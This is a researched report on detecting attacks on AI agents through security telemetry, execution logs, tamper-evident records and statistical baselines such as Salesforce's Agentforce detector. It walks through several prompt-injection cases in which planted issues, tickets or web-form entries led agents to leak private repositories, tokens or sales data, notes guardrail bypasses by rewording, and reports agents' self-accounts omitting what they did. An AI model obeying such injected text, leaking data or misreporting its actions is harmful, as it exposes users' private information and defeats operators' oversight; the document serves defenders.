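# Detecting new attacks on AI systems: security telemetry, baselines of agent behaviour, and sharing threat signals between organisations

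## Why are known attack patterns not enough to protect AI systems?

Defenders detect attacks on AI systems by recording what an AI model does and searching the records for signs that someone is misusing it. Most of the recent work concerns agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as databases, shells and web services. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that an agent keeps state from one turn to the next and plans several steps towards a goal. Each action is a tool call, in which the model writes the tool's name and arguments, ordinary software runs the tool, and the model receives the result as more text.

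Security operations centres, the teams that receive an organisation's alarms and decide which ones to investigate, have long relied on stored patterns of earlier attacks. These patterns still catch many attacks, but an attacker can now steal data through an agent that takes only the steps it has permission to take.

### A theft made of permitted steps

A small and fully documented case comes from Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), a demonstration on repositories that the security company had prepared for the purpose. The user had connected the Claude Desktop application to GitHub, a site where programmers keep code, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to models. The user owned a public repository with a Pacman game in it and several private ones. The session then ran as follows:

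1. The user asked the agent to look at the open issues (bug reports and requests) in the public repository, and the agent fetched them.
2. Anyone may file an issue on a public repository, and an attacker had filed one. It complained that the author deserved more recognition, and asked the reader to go through all the author's repositories and add a chapter about the author.
3. The agent read the private repositories. The user's credentials allowed this.
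4. The agent opened a pull request, a proposed change to the code, on the public repository. The credentials allowed this too. The text included the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary, and anyone on the internet could read it.

The attacker didn't break into any system, and the tools were genuine. Invariant Labs attributed the flaw to the architecture of agents, not to GitHub's server code. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, which might have stopped the theft at the third step, but many users choose "Always Allow" and stop reviewing the calls.

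The attacker's issue is an example of prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or operator's. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), traces the weakness to developers joining their own instructions and untrusted content into a single prompt, because current models enforce no security boundary between the two. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited*, which comments on the GitHub case, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the conditions that let an injection steal data: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out.

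The same conditions keep occurring together. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes an attack on GitHub's own agent. An organisation had set the agent to read newly assigned issues and post replies, and had given it read access to the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Researchers at Noma Security opened a public issue, and the agent copied the contents of a restricted file into a public comment.

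A third case involves Salesforce, a platform that hosts customer records for many organisations. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that researchers at Zenity Labs typed instructions into a web form that strangers use to send an organisation their contact details. The form's contents went straight into the organisation's records. When one of Salesforce's Agentforce agents later processed the record during normal work, it queried company names and deal sizes and leaked them through DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. The researchers needed no login, and nobody at the organisation had to click on anything.

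Checking each call by itself does not catch a leak made up of permitted actions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that retrieves a confidential quarterly document, summarises it, drafts a message and sends it. The user is allowed to do all four things, but together they may still leak confidential information. *ToolGuardian* (2026) gives the example of a database read followed by an update to an outside project board. Both papers respond with rules about how data flows from one call to another. In the five-plane design, an agent that has read something confidential cannot send anything outside for the rest of the session. Invariant Labs proposed a cruder rule that limits an agent to one repository per session.

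Rules of this kind are worth having where they fit, but they also block legitimate work. The user in the four-step example had asked for a message about the document, and a company that blocks every such session blocks work its staff want done. Somebody also has to foresee the dangerous flow before writing the rule. Even with these rules, a company still has to judge whether a permitted action makes sense for this agent. Sharad's *The Insider Threat That Doesn't Sleep*, written for the monitoring company Splunk, explains that identity shows who acted and authorisation shows whether they were allowed to, but neither shows whether anyone expected the action.

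To judge that, a defender needs telemetry, the records a system produces about its own activity, collected for monitoring. For agents, the most useful telemetry often comes from the execution layer, which covers the agent's tool calls, queries, and file and network access rather than the text it read and wrote.

### Signatures and anomalies

One of the two basic ways to find an attack in telemetry is to look for signatures, which are stored patterns that identify known attacks. A signature might be the hash of a malicious file, an address an attacker has used or a phrase that recurs in injected prompts. The monitoring system compares each event with its stored signatures and raises an alarm when one matches. This takes little computation, and the alarms are easy to explain because each pattern was written for a particular attack. However, signatures miss attacks that nobody has written a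 pattern for yet, as well as old attacks that have been altered so that they no longer match.

Attacks on AI agents can be written in ordinary prose, which an attacker can easily reword. Park's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* describes an agent that sorts support tickets and, after reading a malicious one, posts every authentication token from a production database in a public comment thread. It uses its own service account and its approved tools. The ticket contains no exploit string or malformed data for a filter to match, and no alert fires. Filters that use a model to recognise injected text are more flexible than fixed patterns, but they still depend on resemblance to earlier examples. Invariant Labs, which sells a competing product, found that many off-the-shelf detectors missed its attack, but gave no figures. In the GitHub case, guardrails against exactly this abuse were in place, and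 a slight change of wording got past them.

The other way is to learn a description of normal behaviour, called a baseline, from past records and use a monitoring system to compare new behaviour against it. An anomaly is behaviour that departs from the baseline by more than a set amount, and it may be harmless.

Dorothy Denning gave this method its general form in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She assumed that anyone who exploits a weakness in a system will use the system abnormally. If so, a defender can find the intrusion in the usage records without knowing the weakness. Each record lists who acted, what they did, to which object, any resulting error, the resources used and the time. The detection system builds profiles from these records, such as how often a given user reads a given kind of file, and compares each new observation with the relevant profile.

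One of Denning's statistical tests illustrates what "departs by more than a set amount" means. It uses the mean *m* and standard deviation *s* of past observations, and raises an alarm when a new observation falls outside *m* ± *d* × *s*, where *d* is a chosen number. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/*d*² of observations fall outside this range, whatever the shape of the distribution. If an agent reads two repositories in an average session, with a standard deviation of one, and *d* is 4, the alarm sounds above six repositories and at most one harmless session in sixteen sets it off. Real data usually stay well under that maximum rate, but at a thousand sessions a day it would permit 62 false alarms. A thief who takes data from three private repositories would not set off the alarm.

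The second method therefore misses attacks that look like ordinary work, as do simple warning signs. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the NCSC advises organisations to monitor their logs for suspicious activity such as failed tool calls. This should catch an attacker who is testing what an agent can access, but a session like the one at Invariant Labs might not contain any failed calls.

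### Three things "new" can mean

How much a baseline helps depends on what is new about the attack, and the word covers at least three situations.

An attack may use a flaw that the software's makers have not found. Salesforce had a safeguard that removed untrusted web addresses from an agent's output, and the Zenity researchers found a way around it. They reported the bypass in June 2026, and Salesforce closed it on August 18. A baseline contains no information about such a flaw, but it may still help reveal an attack that uses it if the agent looks up a domain that no earlier session had contacted and the defender was recording lookups.

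Agents also make old flaws more important, which people easily mistake for the discovery of new flaws. Park's example is a popular connector between agents and the Postgres database that promised read-only access. Someone had publicly disclosed a way around that restriction more than a year earlier, and a defender who had read the disclosure could have written a signature for it. The connector still shipped with the flaw, and users downloaded it more than 100,000 times before Park's team reported the problem in January 2026. No human would have typed the required commands by accident, but an agent may issue them because a support ticket describes them.

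An attack can also be new only in how it combines old techniques. In June 2023 the researcher Johann Rehberger showed that injected text could make a Bing agent leak data through the images it displayed, and more than two years later Zenity noted that the technique was still relevant on other companies' products. The Salesforce attack combined a planted web form, an agent allowed to display links or images, and a leak through DNS. A defender might know each of these parts but have no pattern for the combination. Because each step may be common by itself, a baseline can reveal such an attack only if it describes which steps normally follow one another. The steps can also be far apart in time. Chu points out that text an attacker plants in an agent's long-term memory can take effect weeks later, in a session with no visible connection to the first.

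The remaining situation is the misuse of permissions that the agent legitimately holds, where there may be no flaw to repair and no malicious file or address to search for. A baseline has its greatest advantage over a signature in these cases, but only if the agent's behaviour is regular. If the Pacman user's agent had spent months answering questions about one public repository, sudden access to the private ones would stand out. If it had been a general assistant that moved between all the user's repositories every day and often opened pull requests, the theft would look like normal activity.

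The Salesforce case involved all three, and the August repair fixed only the unknown flaw. The Zenity researchers warned that any agent that reads strangers' submissions, displays rich content and can query sensitive data carries the same risk.

### Sommer and Paxson's objection

Denning ended the 1987 paper with open questions, including whether anyone could distinguish anomalies caused by intrusions from other anomalies. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, who worked on monitoring real networks, gave a discouraging answer in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They had noticed that researchers kept publishing machine-learning anomaly detectors that hardly anyone ran in practice.

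Sommer and Paxson concluded that machine learning is better at finding activity similar to what it has seen than at finding new activity. A spam filter works because it is trained on many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, so it learns what separates them. An anomaly detector has examples of normal activity only and must treat everything else as suspect. This is safe only if the examples cover all normal behaviour, which they never do on a real network. Machine learning would therefore be better at catching variants of known attacks, although people usually want it for detecting new ones.

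Sommer and Paxson also stressed that an anomaly is not necessarily an attack. A detector can show that a machine sent an unusual amount of data last night, but someone has to find out whether the cause was a thief or a backup. Errors do more harm here than in most uses of machine learning. A bad film recommendation wastes a moment, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed intrusion can be a disaster. Three measures help distinguish these errors. The false positive rate is the share of harmless events that raise an alarm, precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, and recall is the share of real attacks that raise an alarm. A detector with a low false positive rate can still have poor precision because attacks are rare. Sommer and Paxson still recommended anomaly detection, but with narrow detectors, each built for a threat the defender understands and used where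 normal behaviour is fairly stable.

The objection may apply less to an agent with one job than to a university's network traffic, because the agent has few tools and their names carry meaning. Sharad goes further and argues that existing methods for detecting dishonest employees will be enough once monitoring systems can track what agents do. Splunk sells such methods. However, an agent adapts each step to the result of the last, so its normal behaviour may vary widely. Sharad partly concedes this, noting that judging an agent's speed by human standards produces many false positives, while treating the agent as plain automation risks missing the anomaly.

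Published tests don't yet show whether a baseline of an agent's behaviour finds attacks that nobody has seen before, or mainly variants of old ones along with many harmless oddities. *ChainWatch* (2026), a design for detecting multi-step attacks, needed labelled recordings of sessions in which harmless-looking calls build up to an attack. No existing benchmark had them, so the evaluation works out on paper which rules documented attacks would trigger. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) found no work in its reviewed literature that directly tackled anomaly detection at the execution layer; the nearest approaches monitored tool use. Chu surveyed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that unfold across sessions. That survey mostly leaves out vendors' reports and conference talks, so companies may know more than the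 literature shows.

### From record to shared signal

In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, and four other agencies released joint guidance on adopting AI agents (CISA, 2026). They warn of multi-step attacks that spread from one component to the next, and call for continuous monitoring. This monitoring involves a series of connected steps, which the GitHub theft can illustrate.

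Detection starts with a record of the session that shows which repositories the agent read, in what order, on whose behalf and after reading what. A monitoring system compares the record with a baseline for that agent and raises an alarm because the agent has read a private repository and then written to a public one, which it had never done before. An analyst in the security operations centre opens the session, finds the attacker's issue and confirms the theft. The analyst may then go threat hunting, which means starting from a hypothesis and searching records for attacks that raised no alarm. In this case, the hypothesis is that the same attacker has filed similar issues elsewhere.

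Next, the analyst turns the finding into a rule, and the attack becomes a known one. Such rules, along with queries, classifiers and fingerprints, make up a monitoring system's detection content. Finally, the analyst shares the finding with others. They can share an indicator, which is a concrete trace that others can search for, such as the attacker's account name or a fingerprint of the malicious prompt. A fingerprint is a short code derived from the prompt that lets others find similar prompts without seeing its text. Attackers replace accounts and wording within minutes. A description of their methods, or tradecraft, usually stays useful for longer but takes more work to turn into a detection.

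The later links matter because the earlier ones are often too slow to protect the first victim. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026) reports that agents make hundreds of tool calls a minute and that an attack of several steps can finish within seconds. By the time an analyst opens the alarm, the salary is on a public page, and a shared rule can protect only the other tenants whose agents have not yet read the attacker's text.

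## What must be recorded to judge what an agent did?

The behavioural methods that Sharad recommends require a clear view of what the agent does, which no single log provides. An agent's work leaves traces in its conversation with the model, in the software that runs its tools, on the machine it runs on and in the services it contacts. An attack that is obvious in one of these places may not show up in the others.

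### What each source reveals

A log of prompts and replies shows an injected instruction in the attacker's own words. In the GitHub theft, it would contain the planted issue. But it is a poor guide to what the agent did next, especially if only the agent's own account survives. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), observers correctly answered 52% of questions about the state of coding tasks when they used the agents' reports, and 93% when they used the full execution context. One agent reported testing its work with a fake version of a database program, but did not identify the two scripts involved or explain what each one did.

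Many models also write out reasoning before they act, and an operator can record it where the provider exposes it. This record might show that an agent treated a stranger's text as an instruction, though a model's actions may not match the reasoning it wrote. Uber runs a system that reconstructs each sequence of prompt, reasoning, tool calls and outcome. The trade outlet SecurityBrief reports that the system covers more than 200,000 agent sessions a day on 30,000 endpoints. So a large company can collect this material, but the figure doesn't measure how many attacks the system catches.

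Tool calls show which action the agent chose and, if the log includes the arguments, what it acted on. Tool names alone reveal little, because coding agents routinely read files and open pull requests. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) describes a scenario in which a poisoned issue leads a coding agent to read cloud credentials from a developer's disk and send them out in a web request. Nobody notices for days, because each logged call looks normal and nothing connects the credential read to the request. A single log entry can also cover many actions. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, gave an agent a tool that runs a script in a single call. The agent took 86% of its 1,283 actions through these scripts, and the logs held one entry per script.

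Query logs kept by the database or document store fill part of that gap. In Park's support-ticket attack, such a log would show the query that fetched the authentication tokens, but not the ticket that prompted the query or the public comment where the tokens ended up. It would also list the query under the agent's service account, which may act for many people.

Records of operating-system processes matter most when an agent can run commands on a computer, and they capture little when all of its tools are remote services. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that installs an hourly scheduled task on an attacker's instructions. An hour later, the system's scheduler, which is separate from the agent, starts a shell that connects to the attacker. The agent's own trace shows the installation but not the shell. Ordinary system monitoring shows the shell and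 can trace the files involved back to the agent's process, but not to the conversation that led to them.

Network logs show traffic to unusual destinations, such as the lookups in the Salesforce leak. They are much less useful when the data leave through a service the agent uses every day, as in the GitHub theft. Attackers can exploit this weakness. The security company Elastic notes that the intruders in a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, ran their control traffic through ordinary public services.

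Cloud and identity logs record which account used which permission, and from where. They can reveal a stolen credential being used from a new address or a burst of requests for stored secrets. But when an attacker runs code inside a legitimate process, the code's actions may be logged under that process's service account, so Elastic recommends pairing these logs with records from the machine itself.

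### Linking the person, the agent, the session and the action

Different systems keep these logs, so an investigator has to join them. A shared identifier for each action lets the investigator match an entry in the agent's log to the one at GitHub or in a database. The logs also need to record the person, because one user may routinely access a file that another isn't allowed to access. The agent and its version determine which baseline applies, and the session puts the steps in order.

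An invented record of the last step of the GitHub theft could look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-05-12T09:41:07Z",
  "person": "user:dana",
  "agent": "repo-helper/3.1",
  "session": "s-8841",
  "action": "a-17",
  "after_reading": ["a-12: public issue 4", "a-15: private repository"],
  "tool": "create_pull_request",
  "arguments": {
    "repository": "dana/pacman",
    "visibility": "public",
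    "text_sha256": "c70e..."
  },
  "authorisation": {"grant": "g-209", "issuer": "login.example.com"},
  "result": "created"
}
```

An engineer who only wants to know whether the tool works might log the same event as:

```
09:41:07 INFO create_pull_request ok 412ms
```

An investigator cannot tell from the debug line whose credentials the agent used or which of the sessions running at 09:41 made the call. The line does not show that the repository was public, and it has no link to the issue or the private files. GitHub's log may hold some of these facts, but without a shared identifier the investigator must match entries by time, which is unreliable because agents act so quickly.

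*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses a constructed case to show how much can depend on one field. A firm requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment through a server, which then issues a permission naming the recipient and the file. For one email, the server never issued a permission, so the email broke the rule. The agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window, but this shows only that the agent's interface recorded an event under somebody's account. For another email, the agent's log lacks the shared identifier, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour. Nobody can tell whether that email was allowed, and Zhao warns against reporting a violation just because the permission is missing from the surviving records.

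Draft standards do not yet require everything such a case needs. Zhao points to a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards. The draft's minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. OWASP, a security foundation, does ask developers to log those details. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others, but it does not specify which records would settle a given question.

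### Shared formats in late 2026

If every agent framework names its fields differently, a security team has to rewrite each detection rule for each product. Two open projects are trying to prevent this.

OpenTelemetry defines how software reports its own operations. Its basic unit is a span, a record of one operation with its duration and attributes. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* covers model calls, agent operations, metrics, and events that hold inputs and outputs. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.38 added tool definitions and call details, 1.39 added the Model Context Protocol, 1.40 added document retrieval, and 1.41 began to require the tool's name in each tool-execution span.

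The conventions are still experimental. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by August 21, when their status was still "Development". Version 1.37 renamed the field that identifies the model's provider, but OpenTelemetry asks that existing software built on version 1.36 or earlier keep its old format by default. A detection rule that searches for the new field name will therefore miss events from older software until someone switches that software to the new format.

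The spans come from the agent's framework or from code that developers add to the application. Bao and colleagues observe that a tool call appears only if the framework emits it, and that processes outside the framework do not appear at all. A common format makes these records easier to search but not more complete.

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a general standard for security events. Tenzir explains that it groups events into categories, such as system activity and network activity, and gives each class of event a set of attributes from a common dictionary. An OCSF profile adds a set of related fields to many classes. lmodel's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)*, a rendering of the development version 1.9.0, includes a profile for model operations, retrieval systems and agents. With such a profile, the record of a login or network connection could include the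 identity of the agent behind it.

OCSF is more established than its AI fields. Splunk's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) Takes Flight with v1.0 Schema Release* named Amazon Security Lake and AWS AppFabric as early products built on it. According to AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*, in December 2025 member states of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations body, backed ratifying it as an international standard by June 2026. A company that wants both kinds of data will probably collect OpenTelemetry spans from its agents and OCSF events from its security products, and will have to translate between them.

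### Recording content or only metadata

The formats leave open whether to store what an agent read and wrote, or only the metadata: times, identifiers, tool names, sizes and destinations. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, an unofficial course page, describes capturing content as optional and recommends storing the text elsewhere and linking to it from the spans.

Metadata would be enough to flag the GitHub theft, but not to confirm it. The analyst could not read the planted instruction, or check whether the pull request contained the user's salary or an ordinary bug fix. The analyst also could not make a fingerprint of the prompt for other organisations.

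However, a log that records full content contains a second copy of the salary, which everyone who can search the log can read. Tools that capture an agent's traffic with the model may also record passwords and customers' documents. Zhao recommends that an independent log keep only the fields needed to decide the question at hand, with limits on access and retention.

One compromise is to store a hash, a short code computed from the content. In Zhao's example, the mail gateway stores a hash of each attachment. An investigator who has a confidential file can then check whether that exact file left the company, but if even one character was changed, the hashes will no longer match. Another compromise is to keep the content for a limited time. *aiAuthZ* (2026) stores it in encrypted fields, clears those fields when the retention period ends, and keeps the record of each decision. For most companies,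 it seems sensible to keep linked metadata for every action, and to keep content for a shorter period under tighter access. However, an attack discovered after the content is deleted may be impossible to reconstruct.

Storage need not be a major obstacle, at least for short tasks. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, kept a separate copy of the traffic between coding agents and their models. The copy took 2.78 times the space of the agents' own records, because two of the agents rewrote their whole log at every step and the researchers kept each rewrite. Without the repeated rewrites, it would have needed 1.08 times the space.

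### What a tamper-evident log proves

An intruder who can edit the log can remove the evidence. The usual protection is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash that depends on the entry before it. In *aiAuthZ* the hash of entry *n* is

*h*ₙ = SHA-256(*h*ₙ₋₁, *n*, *record*ₙ)

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function. If someone changes an old record, its hash no longer fits and verification fails at that point. But someone who controls the whole log can change the record and then recompute every later hash. *aiAuthZ* therefore lets operators copy the latest hash to outside storage that nobody can overwrite.

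A secret key offers similar protection, provided the intruder does not have it. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) computed each hash with such a key and tested five kinds of tampering on ten-entry logs, including altering, deleting and reordering entries. Verification detected all 500 attempts. However, none of the five attacks removed entries from the end of the log. A chain shortened this way still passes verification unless someone has kept the latest hash or knows how many entries to expect.

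A hash chain also cannot show that the entries were true or complete when the software wrote them. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two approved emails. In the other, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of the log. Both histories produce the same log, so no check that uses only the agent's log can confirm that every email was approved, however the log is signed. But one authenticated email and a complete list of permissions that does not cover it are enough to disprove the claim.

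Dai and colleagues tested the same weakness on working software. They added a hash chain to the log of the coding agent aider, then made the program around the model leave out a reply in 14 runs and add a made-up sentence in another 14. The chain still verified in all 28 runs. They also audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

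Logs can be incomplete even without an attacker. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, the program rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault, or a similar rejection, affected 19 of 28 runs in one set, and the resulting logs looked complete. Having models read logs carefully did not help much in finding alterations. Given clean logs and copies with one subtle alteration, one model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies but also 42% of the clean ones.

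A second record, kept outside the agent, worked far better. The researchers sent all traffic with the model through a logging proxy and separately recorded every process and file change. They checked the two accounts against each other in both directions, which caught all 28 falsified runs. In a later test, with the rules fixed in advance, the method caught 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 clean logs.

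The outside record can still be wrong. If the agent's software shows the model a false test result, the traffic log records that false result too. In 11 runs of that kind, only the exit code of the test process revealed that the result was false. The method also assumes that the agent can reach the model only through the proxy and that whoever runs the proxy is honest. Most prompt injections do not change the agent's software, so its own log may still be accurate. The outside record becomes essential when an attacker gains a shell and can change what that software logs.

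### Tracing from the operating system

Investigators can get a record from outside the agent by tracing it from the operating system's kernel, the core program through which other programs open files, start processes and use the network. Linux has a mechanism called eBPF that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to capture both system activity and the agent's messages to and from its model, which it reads just before encryption and just after decryption. It links a message to an action if the action comes from the agent's processes, follows within half a second, or contains matching text.

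In one test, a web page told an agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and a second model identified the attack from those 37. Bao and colleagues note that this approach misses the scheduled task, which runs outside the agent's processes and an hour too late. Their tool labels every file the agent writes and passes the label to any process that later opens the file. The tool traced the delayed connection back to the original conversation. In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) built a similar tracer for processes and files, but it does not read the conversation.

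| Study | Tool | Added running time | Workload | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight | 0.4–4.9% (average 2.9%) | Three coding tasks | Delayed actions by unrelated processes |
| Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe | 4.5–8.0% | Three coding tasks | Unknown rate of false and missed links |
| Cui and colleagues | Agent-Warden | 0.2–3.5% | Synthetic bursts of process and file operations | Prompts, network connections, memory-mapped files |

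These overheads look acceptable for many uses, although they were measured in short tests on single machines. Coverage is much less certain, because none of the three studies measured what share of an agent's actions the tracer captures in ordinary work. Cui and colleagues reconstructed the expected chain of events in all 30 repetitions of each configuration, but they had designed that chain themselves. Bao and colleagues tested only two attacks.

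Theodoro measured how many actions go unrecorded when telemetry fails by shutting down the programs that forward the logs for 15 to 45 seconds in runs of about two minutes. The agents' own spans missed 19% of actions on average, the servers' access logs missed 30%, and 6.8% of actions appeared in no log. Because the outages were forced, these figures do not indicate the usual rate of loss.

An investigator can sometimes estimate how many actions are missing by borrowing a method that biologists use to count animals. It compares the logs with the end state, meaning the changes and sent messages that remain after the run:

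actions missing from both ≈ (found only in the end state × found only in the logs) ÷ found in both

Suppose 150 actions appear in both the logs and the end state, 90 only in the logs and 20 only in the end state. The end state shows 150 of the 240 logged actions, or 62.5%. If it shows the same share of the actions the logs lost, those 20 come from a total of 32, which leaves an estimated 12 actions missing from both. The same estimate can be calculated directly as 20 × 90 ÷ 150 = 12.

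Theodoro's 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, after excluding 23 runs that failed checks on the experiment itself. The estimate cannot identify which actions are missing. It also relies on the end state showing lost and logged actions equally well. In simulations where the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that leave no trace in the end state, the interval contained the true count only 19% of the time, and nothing in the output indicated a problem. An attacker who suppressed the records of such actions could cause the same error.

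## How is a statistical baseline of an agent's behaviour built?

Once a defender has usable records, software can learn from them what an agent normally does and score each new session by how far it departs from that norm. Salesforce, whose Agentforce platform Zenity's researchers attacked through a web form, is one of the few companies that have explained in detail how they do this. Matt Rittinghouse and Millie Huang, whom Handelman, in *[un]prompted 2026*, lists as security data scientists at the company, presented its detector in March 2026 at [un]prompted, a conference on AI security.

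Rittinghouse and Huang (2026) reported in *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* that the detector narrows 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts without reading any customer's prompts. A longer account of the talk, based on its transcript and with the same title, lists 55,000 tenants (customer organisations sharing the platform) and more than 12,000 agents active each day. That is roughly 150 prompts a day per active agent.

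Tenants build their own agents, so Salesforce can't specify in advance what they should all do. It also treats prompts as customers' data, which its security team isn't allowed to inspect. The detector therefore works at the execution layer. It is mainly meant to detect agents misusing permissions they legitimately hold, and a prompt filter would miss much of this misuse anyway.

### What the detector measures

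*1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* describes two groups of measures used by the detector. Measures of breadth track how much data an agent reads, including the number of database calls it makes in a session and the proportion of the available data it accesses. The proportion matters because reading the same number of records can mean different things. An agent that reads 88 records out of 90,000 probably has a narrow task, while one that reads 88 out of 90 has copied almost everything.

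Sensitivity measures track which data the agent reads. The detector checks how often agents normally access a given column of a table, whether the column is flagged as personal information, and whether this agent has read it before. Suppose an agent that answers questions about deliveries typically reads 40 customers' addresses in a session, and an attacker gets it to read 40 dates of birth instead. Only the sensitivity measures would change, because the number of records stays the same. These measures would also be more likely than a simple count to detect the GitHub theft, where the agent read only a few repositories but some of them were private.

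All these measures concern what an agent reads, so its scores could look normal even if it reads its usual records and then sends them to an attacker.

The team also tried scoring the complexity of each query, expecting thieves to write complicated ones. But the agents write the queries, so the score mostly reflected the agent's design, and the team dropped it. A query that copies a whole table can also be very short. Simple counts of calls and of access to sensitive data gave better signals for much less work. *[un]prompted March 2026 Talks*, a guide compiled from the conference abstracts, still lists query complexity as one of the detector's baselines.

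Another early design was too slow. To get the context of each query, it had to join several large metadata tables, matching their rows to one another. The team rebuilt the detector to use a single table, which cut retraining time to a third of what it had been. This helps because the baselines need updating every day.

The team recommends choosing measures by testing how much each one helps to predict abuse, then keeping the smallest set that works well enough. This is sensible, but it requires examples of abuse. If most examples come from exercises the defenders designed, the procedure will favour measures that catch attacks the defenders already had in mind.

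Salesforce's early engineering logs did not link actions to users and agents, so the security team could not tell a user who legitimately works with a lot of data from an agent that an attacker had taken over. The team had to get the engineers to add this link before the detector could work.

### Scoring a session against three baselines

Security companies were selling baselines of users' and machines' behaviour, under the name "user and entity behaviour analytics", long before agents became common. Salesforce's detector keeps a baseline for each user and adds one for each agent and one for each organisation. Like Denning's test, it measures how many standard deviations a session lies from each:

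*z* = (*x* − mean) / standard deviation

Here *x* is the new measurement. The table shows an invented example in which a session reads 88 records.

| Baseline (invented figures) | Normal range (mean ± standard deviation) | *z* for 88 records | Records at which *z* reaches 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 40 ± 8 | 6.0 | 64 |
| User | 55 ± 22 | 1.5 | 121 |
| Organisation | 50 ± 20 | 1.9 | 110 |

The session is normal for this user, who might work with several agents and sometimes ask for long reports, but very unusual for the agent, which does one job and reads about the same amount each time. A detector with only a user baseline would probably ignore it. Salesforce's team found that agent baselines produce substantially fewer false positives than user baselines alone, because an agent's logic constrains what it does. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* gives no figures for the difference.

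Converting a *z* of 6 into a probability requires an assumption about how the data are distributed. If the number of records per session followed a bell curve, a harmless session would score 6 or more about once in a billion. Without that assumption, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at most one session in 36 lies that far from the mean. Record counts are often lopsided, with many small sessions and a few enormous ones, so the true rate could be far above one in a billion. Salesforce's plan to shut sessions down automatically when their scores are "statistically impossible" could therefore stop harmless sessions more often than a bell curve would predict.

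Salesforce's *Forensic Behavioral Analysis*, a guide for customers who want to build their own detectors, applies the same formula to a fictitious employee, Emma Martin, whose account normally processes 99 rows a day with a standard deviation of 36.44. On the day she starts collecting data to take to a new employer, it processes 4,151 rows. That gives a *z* of 111, which would exceed almost any threshold. A thief who took 150 rows a day would have a *z* of 1.4 and could continue undetected for weeks.

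The guide counts AI agents among the accounts that customers should monitor this way, but its sample code has a weakness that mainly affects very regular agents. If an account's daily total has never varied, its standard deviation is zero, and the code sets the score to zero to avoid dividing by it. An agent that had read exactly 40 records every day could read 4,000 without setting off this test. People are rarely so regular, but an agent with one scheduled job might be. Setting a minimum value for the standard deviation would fix the problem.

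Salesforce's Agentforce detector updates its baselines overnight and scores each session against the previous day's baseline. The baseline therefore never includes the session being scored, which is important when the history is short. An extreme session would raise both the mean and the standard deviation of a baseline that included it. In a group of *n* sessions that includes the one being scored, no session can be more than (*n* − 1)/√*n* standard deviations above the mean. With 14 sessions the maximum is about 3.5, so a threshold of 4 would never raise an alarm.

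### Why three alarms can amount to one

The detector combines the three levels into one priority for each alert, so that the other two can offset noise in any one of them. The method of combining them can determine whether a session raises an alarm. The invented session scores 6.0, 1.5 and 1.9, which average 3.1. With a threshold of 3, a rule that uses the average barely raises an alarm, and a rule that requires only one high score also raises one. A rule that requires all three scores to exceed 3 misses the session, even though its behaviour is highly unusual for that agent.

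*1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* argues that three deviations together are much harder to produce by chance than one. *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, a companion page, calls the combination "statistically near-impossible by chance". That description would be fair if the three tests were independent. If each independent test had a 1% chance of flagging a harmless session, all three would flag one harmless session in a million.

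But all three scores come from the same session. In the example, each test compares the number of records the session read with a different limit: 64 for the agent, 110 for the organisation and 121 for the user. A session that reads more than 121 records exceeds all three limits, so requiring the tests to agree is the same as running only the user test. If 1% of harmless sessions read more than 121 records, all three alarms go off together 10,000 times as often as the calculation for independent tests predicts.

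Using several measures helps less than one might expect, because these also tend to rise together. For example, a request for an annual review may lead an agent to make more calls, read a larger share of the data and open columns it rarely needs. The agent's baseline also overlaps with the organisation's, because the organisation's history includes the agent's past sessions.

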